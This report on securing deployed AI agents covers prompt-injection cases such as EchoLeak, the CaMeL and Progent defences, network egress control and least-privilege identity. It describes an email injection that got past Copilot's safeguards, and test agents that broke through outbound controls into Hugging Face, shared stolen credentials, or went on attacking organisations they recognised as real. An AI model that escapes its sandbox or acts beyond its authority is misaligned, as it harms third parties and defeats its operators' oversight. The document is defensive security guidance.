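Providers can update the safeguards around a model much more easily than the model itself. In one set of Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% against the same model with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

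### EchoLeak and the product around the model

A provider can sometimes stop an attack completely without changing the model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, phrased as ordinary business text, and Microsoft's injection filter did not flag it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It followed the instructions and put some of that material in a web address in its answer. A second safeguard should have removed outside links, but it did not recognise the link's format. The employee's software then loaded the address as it would load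 a picture, without the employee clicking on anything. A third safeguard allowed connections only to approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. The attack depended on the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email, but also on faults in conventional software, which developers could find and repair.

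Blocking one attack route can leave others open. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and hid data in a link, but the employee had to click the link. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant more bluntly, by no longer displaying links. This removed a convenience, but its developers did not have to predict every form a malicious link might take.

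Only the provider can make such repairs to a hosted product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a comparable attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025. The stolen data would have been sent from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own machines. The provider fixed the flaw in early August.

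Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software flaws. The catalogue suited this case because the flaw was in a named product and Microsoft could say it had fixed the flaw. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

A vulnerability identifier is much less helpful for a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection than for a specific software flaw. No model version is free of the weakness, so there are no fixed versions to list, and a list of every wording that works would never be complete. A customer would learn more from attack success rates for each version in each kind of use, measured by an independent tester with adaptive attacks.

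### Taking the choice of action away from untrusted text

If nobody can reliably filter or patch the weakness, designers can arrange the system so that injected text has little influence over what it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that does this by separating the plan from the data.

CaMeL assumes that the person giving the agent its task is trustworthy. The retailer's customers are not, so the company would have to supply the task itself, such as "handle this ticket under the refund policy". The system would then work as follows:

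1. A first model receives the task and a list of tools, but never the customer's message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program extracts the order number and the complaint, looks up the order, refunds its price if the goods arrived damaged, and replies to the customer.
2. A second model reads the message and fills in the fields that the program needs, such as "4471" and "damaged". This model has no access to tools.
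3. A conventional program called an interpreter runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may receive it, and carries those labels over to anything it calculates from the value.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the company has written. One rule might require the refund amount to come from the order database, and another might require the order to belong to the sender.

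Suppose the message contains a hidden command to email another customer's address to an outsider. The command might fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong order number or complaint. The plan contains no step that sends records to outsiders, and the interpreter would reject an order belonging to somebody else. This protection does not depend on anyone recognising the attack, so an attacker gains little by rewording it.

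The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing email and making bookings. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL has the most difficulty when the right plan depends on the untrusted text, such as when a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules.

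*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. But it calls CaMeL a useful addition to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that carries stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents came from. Microsoft has developed a similar approach called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

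CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, but not whether a statement is true. A customer could still convince the second model that an intact kettle was cracked, just as they could convince a human support worker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that requires no special software. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

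- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The support agent has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, queries the order database and issues refunds. Under the rule, the retailer would have to remove one property or have a person approve the agent's actions. It could limit the agent to general product questions, which require no access to orders, or let it read messages and orders but only draft refunds and replies for an employee to approve.

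Meta also allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. For example, a research agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. Any injected instructions it picked up would still be in its prompt, but it could not send the files anywhere.

The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it is coarse, because a $34 refund and a $50,000 transfer both count as changes to the outside world. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it, that some useful background tasks do not fit the rule, and that the rule does not replace least privilege. David C relays a finer test from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The support agent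 could then look up only the sender's orders, whatever instructions the message contained.

Filtering applies to prompt injection with changes, because an organisation can use a filter to reduce the number of attacks but cannot rely on it as a fix. Patching applies unchanged to the software around a model, but not to the model's own susceptibility, which retraining can reduce but has not removed. These conclusions would change if a defence kept resisting well-funded attackers who knew exactly how it worked, across many kinds of task, or if a model design enforced the boundary between instructions and data within the model's computation.

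## Network segmentation and outbound access for agents

When a hidden instruction gets past the filter and a support agent follows it, the harm depends on what the agent can connect to. A firewall blocks connections to unapproved addresses regardless of why the agent attempts them, so the same rule works against an injected command and against an agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved.

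Organisations have long used segmentation and egress control to limit such harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for networking* (2026) tell organisations to keep servers functionally separate and minimise the connections between them. In separate guidance, the Directorate (2026) recommends controlled gateways at the edge of the internet and between an organisation's own networks when these belong to different security domains. Both rules apply to any server, including one that runs an agent.

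### Designing the support agent's network

Suppose the retailer runs a downloaded model in its own cloud account. Its security team starts by listing the connections a refund needs. Apart from the customer, only the payment service is outside the company, and none requires the open web.

Next, the team divides the components into zones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference (running the model) where possible. The retailer could put the harness in an execution zone, the serving stack and weights in an inference zone, and the document store and order database in a tools zone. The harness needs its own zone because it handles text from strangers, which makes it a likely starting point for an attack. If it shared a machine with the serving stack, an attacker who took over the harness might also be able to copy the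 weights.

The firewalls between zones then deny every connection that no rule permits. Each rule also sets which side may open the connection. The harness may open a connection to the serving stack, which returns text over the same connection, but the serving stack may not open one to the harness or the internet. The two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face tried to connect to an attacker's machine when loaded. In this inference zone, their code would still run, but the connection would fail.

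The team writes an allowlist of approved destinations for outside connections. The support agent's list has one entry, the payment service.

Filtering by address alone is too coarse. The payment service may use the same address for refunds, payments to new recipients and changes to the retailer's bank details, and encryption hides which of these a request is for. The team therefore sends outbound requests through a proxy. The harness makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts the request, checks it against the rules, adds the credential and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The proxy can allow a $34 refund for order 4471 and reject an attempt to pay a new recipient.

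The finished design permits these connections while the agent is running:

| From | To | Permitted | Refused, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Gateway | Send a message and receive the reply | Open the administration page |
| Gateway | Harness | Pass on an accepted message | Change the standing instructions |
| Harness | Serving stack | Send a prompt and receive text | Read or replace the weights |
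| Harness | Document store | Search and read support documents | Add or edit a document |
| Harness | Order database | Look up the orders of the customer who wrote | List other customers' orders |
| Harness | Outbound proxy | Request a refund | Contact any other address |
| Outbound proxy | Payment service | Refund up to $50 on an order in the current ticket | Pay a new recipient |
| Every other component | Log store | Add entries | Read, change or delete entries |

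On an unsegmented network, each of the seven internal components could connect to the other six, which makes 42 possible routes. The table permits 11, and six of those only carry log entries. Administrators also need a route for maintenance, which the team can keep closed the rest of the time. The harness has no route to a package index because the team installs the harness's software beforehand in a separate build environment.

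The rules also have to cover DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses. A lookup can reach a server that the name's owner controls, so an attacker can receive data included in the name being looked up, even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. For agents on developers' machines, NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, the servers that answer them. A resolver that forwards every lookup would still pass the data on, so the retailer's resolver should answer only for names that the agent needs.

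If the retailer called a provider's model instead, it would have no inference zone, and the allowlist would need a second entry for the provider.

### What can leave by a permitted route

A permitted destination can carry data out if it accepts uploads or relays requests, as an approved Microsoft service did in the EchoLeak attack.

Services with many customers create a similar gap. A storage company may use one address for all its customers, so a rule that lets an agent save files to the retailer's account could also let it save them to an attacker's. With a model provider, an attacker could include their own key in a message and have the agent send data to the attacker's account at an approved address. The proxy can prevent this by checking the account as well as the address, and by replacing any key in the request with the retailer's own.

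An agent limited to reading web pages can still send data out, because it chooses the page addresses it requests and the phrases it searches for, and both can contain data.

The support agent has no web access, but it has two smaller channels for sending data out. One is the note that might accompany a refund. Suppose the note can hold 140 characters and an attacker can read it. At 1,000 refunds a day, the notes could carry 140 kilobytes, enough for 700 customer records of 200 bytes each. If the proxy instead accepted only one of eight fixed reasons, each refund could carry three bits, for a daily total of 375 bytes, or less than two records.

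The other way data can leave is in the reply to the customer, which the retailer cannot block without ending the service. If the customer is the attacker, the reply can include anything the harness has fetched. A bandwidth limit does not suit such small amounts of data, so the retailer has to rely on the order database to return only that customer's orders.

The proxy is also a target because it can read customers' data and holds the payment credential, much as a LiteLLM gateway holds the API keys for model providers. It needs to be updated promptly and kept in its own restricted network zone.

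### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although they had no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in an isolated container with controls on outbound connections.

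OpenAI let agents that needed to install software get packages from Artifactory, a program inside the research network, so that their containers did not have to contact public package indexes. But Artifactory could reach the internet, and it had previously unknown flaws. On 9 July, after the outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly, the agent exploited Artifactory and reached the internet through it.

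The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used two other outside services, one to store stolen credentials and the other to relay traffic. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Artifactory also connected agents that should have worked separately. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service, and they used it to exchange messages, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials they had found. This is one reason to give the support agent's harness read-only access to the document store. If the harness could add documents, an instruction hidden in one customer's message could affect every later ticket.

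Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier chances to close the route. Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May and gained administrator control of it on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After Artifactory failed on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

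OpenAI had fixed the known flaws but kept the route. From 20 July it denied all outbound access, and it later removed Artifactory from the environment. It now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. It enforces these limits around each sandbox and the wider cluster of machines, and has added controls to stop the software inside from changing them.

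To look for indirect routes, the retailer's team can take each service the harness can reach and add to the table what that service can reach. For example, if the document store can import web pages, the harness may have an outside connection that the original table doesn't show.

### Tests that left the internet open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found a different fault. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so together they made up three incidents.

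According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a live connection, so the agents didn't have to defeat a network boundary.

| Model | Runs | What the model reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name | It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data |
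| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | PyPI, where it published a malicious package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to enter more of that company's systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It broke into the application |

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by then had noticed the intrusion. The models had used only basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no password.

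Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had reason to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. That fairly describes how the runs began, but Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and did not stop. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then convinced itself otherwise. Only the internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A sentence in the prompt therefore did not replace blocking the connection, and it made real systems look fictional.

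Security staff can detect this fault with a simple test. Before each run, a program inside the test environment can try to contact several outside addresses, and the run should not start if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic says careful checks of every internet path could have revealed the problem sooner. The retailer should run the same check on its support agent after every network change, because a new rule can accidentally open a route.

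Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often agents break through boundaries, because no boundary blocked them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later review found a fourth model that had reached the internet, and that all four cases came from tests built by the same partner. The cases are therefore better evidence about that partner's configuration than about the models.

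The UK's AISI deliberately left its internet connection open, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

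AISI says the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. In one case, an agent submitted code to the maintainer of a software project, who rejected it. AISI discovered the activity because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Monitoring outbound connections was useful even though AISI had chosen not to block them.

The 10 runs are 8% of the total. That is far more than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the figures aren't directly comparable because AISI's agents all had internet access and AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Mythos 5's share suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when agents have internet access, although two challenges are too few to rank models.

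The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how AISI designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing.

### What these failures mean for deployed agents

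All three organisations had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had asked the agents to break into computers. Neither condition applies to a support agent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and harness from its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI measured this itself, on the same kind of test, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere.

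The test agents also had more powerful tools than the support agent. OpenAI's agents could run commands and their own programs, so the network was one of the few limits on what they could contact. The support agent's model can only name a tool and supply its inputs, and the harness determines what is sent. For such an agent, the network rules are a second barrier in case someone finds a flaw in the harness, but they matter more for an agent that writes and runs code.

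Production has risks that the tests lacked. Customers can deliberately attack the support agent, and it handles real orders and money. A retailer is also likely to have fewer people watching its network than OpenAI, which still took until 19 July to detect suspicious activity inside its own systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably concludes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases don't establish an industry pattern but do make the risk more than hypothetical.

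The Australian Signals Directorate has since published guidance on tests of this kind. *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) covers tests of AI for cyber security work. It focuses on agents that can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on models whose safeguards testers have reduced. It explicitly excludes production environments, which the Directorate's broader guidance on adopting agents covers.

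Much of the advice still applies to a deployed agent, with some adjustments.

| Advice for tests | What the retailer would do in production |
|---|---|
| Work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access | The same, using the table of permitted connections |
| Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly | The same, without interrupting refunds already in progress |
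| Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure staff can isolate systems | The same, with a plan to pass open tickets to people |
| Use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests | Apply them to the live network, after trying each change on a copy |

The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and Anthropic's incidents support that warning. The main difference between testing and deployment is that a deployed agent needs some real connections. A test can use invented customers and a fake payment service, so its operators can close nearly every connection. The retailer can use a closed copy of its system to test a new model or tool before giving it access to real orders.

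### What closing access costs

Complete disconnection is the safest option for agents that can do without outside services. The technology news site DIGIT reports that, for particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers the most robust approach to be an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. The downloaded information can become out of date, and the agent cannot fetch anything its operators did not anticipate it would need.

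Disconnecting agents from the internet also makes tests of hacking ability less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh such realism against the risk.

The support agent would lose very little, because refunds don't require the open web. It might be unable to check a courier's tracking page, for example. The retailer could solve this by adding a tool that sends the courier a tracking number from the order database and returns the delivery status. That adds one destination and one action to the table. General web access would also solve it, but an injected instruction could then make the agent send data almost anywhere.

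An AI research assistant's outbound access is hard to restrict because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. The NCSC suggests a proxy that requires a person to approve connections outside the agreed limits. If the assistant made 1,000 requests a day and 5% fell outside those limits, someone would have to review 50 a day. NVIDIA recommends tightly scoped allowlists partly because they reduce the fatigue of approving many requests. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the assistant could instead browse freely if it had no access to private data.

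Blocking an agent's access can also lead it to probe its boundary. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to compromise Artifactory. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages.

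The figures come from agents under test, and hard tasks may lead to more probing for several reasons, including that agents spend longer on them. The figures still suggest that operators should check whether an agent can finish its task with the access it has. The support agent should also have an easy way to stop. If the courier's service is down, the agent should pass the ticket to a person, and the retailer should count that as a correct result when evaluating the agent.

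Network segmentation and denial by default apply to deployed agents without changes. Teams must extend outbound allowlists to cover accounts and actions as well as addresses, and must also check where each approved service can connect. Telling an agent that it has no internet access does not work as a network control. Organisations could relax these limits if independent tests of production agents, with their normal safeguards on, showed that they rarely probed their boundaries. If agents repeatedly broke through well-maintained proxies, organisations would have to disconnect them completely or stop using them for work that needs outside access.

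## Identity and least privilege for agents

The retailer's network rules let the support agent's harness query the order database, but only for the orders of the customer who wrote in. A firewall can permit the connection, but it can't distinguish one customer's orders from another's. The database has to enforce the per-customer limit, so each query has to identify the program making it, the customer it is for and its purpose.

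Organisations usually answer these questions with accounts. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup, and has fixed permissions because the program does the same job every time. A user account belongs to a person, who does more varied work and is accountable for it.

### Service account, user or neither

A service account is a poor fit for the support agent, even though the agent is software that runs all day without anyone logging in. Each ticket concerns a different customer, so a fixed set of permissions would have to cover every customer's orders. An attacker whose message hijacks the agent could then use it to request any of them.

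An agent that works for an employee often uses the employee's account instead of its own. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes it as common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. The agent then has all of the employee's access, its actions appear in the logs as hers, and the security team can't lock the agent out without locking her out too.

Agents also differ from programs and people in ways that complicate record-keeping. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an industry group, planned to extend its framework for digital identity risks to agents but wrote a separate one instead. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and anyone can make many copies of it. Its abilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift".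 The retailer would face this problem if it added a tool to the support agent and never reviewed the account.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. In practice, this means the agent authenticates like a service account but gets part of its authority from whoever it is currently working for.

### Practices that carry over

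A separate identity for each agent works as it does for any other program, and lets the logs show which one made a query.

Short-lived credentials are also useful for AI agents. The attackers who entered LiteLLM's agent platform in October used a master key that had leaked 136 days earlier. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to them. Workload identity, a way to identify running programs, makes such short lifetimes practical. In SPIFFE, a workload identity standard, a trusted service on the machine checks which program is asking, for example from its container image and operating-system account. The service then issues a signed identity document that expires soon afterwards and renews it automatically, so the program doesn't need a permanent password in a settings file.

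Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends methods that tie a token to its rightful user, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). With DPoP, the program using the token keeps a private key and signs a short proof with each request, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key.

The proxy adds the payment credential to the support agent's requests, which keeps the credential out of the model's prompt. Project Navi, a small company, proposed a stricter version to NIST for agents that write software. The untrusted agent, a broker, and a privileged program that carries out approved work each run in a separate container. In both designs, a hijacked agent can still misuse a service through the proxy or broker, but the attacker can't steal the credential and use it later.

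Many services verify a signed token without contacting the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens expire five minutes after they are issued, these services will accept a revoked one for at most five minutes.

Staff also can't revoke an account they don't know exists. Robert Saul manages the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers respond to attacks. His *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories. He recommends listing each one with its permissions, its owner and a tested way to revoke it, but he doesn't say how many customers lack such a list.

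The retailer should revoke the support agent's credentials on the day it retires the agent. Kantara's list of risks, as Biometric Update reports it, includes identities left behind after an organisation retires an agent, and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit. NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and other widely accessible places, and notes that such problems are not new.

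### A token that names two parties

When an agent works for someone, a service should be able to see both of them. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password, has an extension called token exchange that makes this possible. The retailer could use it as follows:

1. The customer signs in to the retailer's website and opens a ticket. The retailer's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the website a token for her.
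2. The harness sends the authorisation server her token along with its own, and asks for access to the order database.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, then issues a new one. It names the customer as the subject, the support agent as the actor and the order database as the only service that should accept it. It expires in five minutes.
4. The database verifies the signature and the expiry time, then returns only orders that this customer may see and this agent may read.

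Token exchange also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. The database would then treat the agent as the customer, and no one could tell from its log which of them had made a request.

This method requires the customer to be signed in. If she emails, the retailer has only the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. The agent could answer general questions by email and send a sign-in link before it opens any order.

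Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to discover and use outside services. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), explains that MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. Versions of the protocol from 2025 require a tool server to reject tokens meant for another service and forbid it from passing on a caller's token. These versions also make authorisation optional, so a tool that supports MCP may not check permissions.

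Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad, such as "read orders". NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request a narrower permission, such as reading only order 4471.

### The support agent's permissions, worked through

The retailer can calculate what the agent may do on each ticket as an intersection of three sets:

permitted = what the customer may see ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

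Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has also bought a lamp. The agent's role lets it read orders and issue refunds of up to $50, but not see payment cards. The ticket concerns only order 4471, for the $34 kettle.

| Request | Customer | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read her lamp order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a stranger's order | No | Yes | No | Refused |
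| Read her payment card number | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Refund $34 on order 4471 | Her order | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $50 on order 4471 | Her order | Yes | No | Refused |

Refunds don't quite fit the formula, because the customer can't issue one. The company gives the agent the power to issue refunds, and the customer's permissions determine which orders qualify.

Conventional software should work out the task's permissions, ideally from an order the customer selects on the website. If a model extracts the order number from her message instead, an injected instruction could change it. The customer's own permissions would still limit the agent to her orders, so a wrong number could expose at most her order for the lamp.

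The benefit is clearest when an attacker hijacks a single request. Suppose the database holds a million orders, and the agent would otherwise share one service account with the returns department's software.

| | Shared service account | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the request can read | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Refunds it can trigger | Up to $50 on any order | Up to $34 on one order |
| How long a stolen credential works | Until staff replace the key | Five minutes |
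| Name in the database log | The shared account | The agent and the customer |

An attacker who takes over the harness itself can do more, because the harness receives a new token with every ticket. At 1,000 tickets a day, each about a different order, the attacker would need almost three years to read every order in the database, whereas the shared account would expose them all at once.

### Why a correct login does not prevent misuse

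When access is limited to the intersection of the program's permissions and the message author's, a stranger's order is safe because the database checks both who wrote the message and which program is calling. Checking only the program leaves the database open to the confused deputy problem, which David C considers the best comparison for prompt injection. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

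Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so its operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

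The fault occurred because the compiler used its own permission for a file that the customer had chosen. Nobody used a false identity. The customer was entitled to run the compiler, and the compiler was entitled to write to the directory. Alan Karp explained on a W3C mailing list that the request involved two files, and that the compiler should have used the customer's permissions for one and its own for the other.

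A stronger login would not have helped, because authentication only establishes who is making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. If a customer's message tells the support agent to fetch a stranger's order, the agent can make that request with its own valid credential. The paper therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted text gets the agent to act with a legitimate user's authority.

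Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies something and grants permission to use it. A customer at Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for her own output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because she had none. Similarly, the retailer's website could supply an unforgeable reference to the customer's order. The database would accept that reference but not a bare order number, so typing a stranger's number would achieve nothing. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents for this reason, and predicts that agents will create confused deputies far faster than earlier software did.

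*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proved that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack, because a program may hold several legitimate capabilities and an attacker may influence which one it uses. For example, an employee's assistant might hold one capability for a confidential report and another for sending email. A hidden instruction could lead it to combine them and email the report to an attacker, which is why CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from.

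### When nobody knows the task in advance

The support agent's permissions are easy to work out because a refund follows the same steps each time. An employee might instead ask an assistant to prepare her for a meeting with a supplier. The assistant could need her calendar, two contracts, a year of emails and the supplier's invoices, and which of these it needs may become clear only after it has read some of them. The NIST concept paper asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

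Many organisations avoid deciding which permissions an agent needs by granting all of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

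One answer is to combine permanent limits with temporary ones. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which a role sets the most an agent may ever do, and each step of a task allows only certain tools. The meeting assistant's role might exclude payroll permanently, while its first step allows only the calendar. Someone still has to decide which tools each step needs, and they may allow too few for the agent to finish or so many that the limit gives little protection.

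A stricter approach checks every tool call against a written policy. AWS recommends putting such checks outside the model's reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that also lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes after each step. A conventional program called a solver then compares the old and new policies. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but one that adds any must be approved by someone or something outside the agent.

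In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and the approver accepts. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to permit only Slack messages addressed to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden command to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this command tricks the model into proposing a tool for sending email, the solver identifies the added permission and the approver can refuse it.

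Shi and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful in both tests, and only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Other defences with similarly good results later failed against attackers who adapted to them. Progent is partly protected against such attackers because rewording a message doesn't change what a rule permits. But an attacker could still persuade the approver, and can misuse any call that the policy already allows. As with CaMeL, the retailer itself would also have to supply the support agent's task.

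Training can somewhat reduce how often agents exceed the authority a task needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined how much authority was sufficient for each of their training tasks, then trained a small four-billion-parameter model not to exceed it. In a test of 400 tasks, the share of cases with excess authority fell by 6.99 percentage points. They conclude that training is a useful extra layer but does not replace permission checks or a sandbox.

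### Limits on what permitted actions add up to

Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up over many calls. If an attacker opened 200 customer accounts, bought a kettle with each and falsely reported all of them cracked, the support agent could pay out $6,800 without exceeding its permissions on any ticket. A limit per customer wouldn't help. A daily limit of $2,000 on the agent's total payouts would stop most of the loss, although honest customers would also have to wait once the agent reached it.

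The payment service should keep the running total of refunds, because agents are easy to copy. If the retailer ran ten copies of the support agent and each counted only its own refunds, a $2,000 limit would allow $20,000 in total.

An agent's total spending is easier to track than what its combined data reveals. A list of teams and a table of average salaries by team may each be harmless, but an agent that combines them can reveal the salary of anyone who is the only member of their team. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to judge the sensitivity of combined data and whether the user is entitled to see the result. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems in authorising agents were limits on such totals and combinations, and enforcement while an agent runs.

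### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the support agent passes a $34 ticket for goods damaged in transit to a separate claims agent, whose role allows payments of up to $500. The claims agent then calls the payment service. If the service checks only the claims agent's credential, it can pay out $500 on the $34 ticket.

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control company Permit.io, argues that existing OAuth methods can manage one agent acting for one user. Problems start when that agent calls another, because the last service in the chain often can't see what the user originally allowed. Permit.io sells software for this, but the token exchange standard supports its claim. A token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but the standard requires services to base their decisions only on the subject and the current agent, and treats the earlier names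 as information only.

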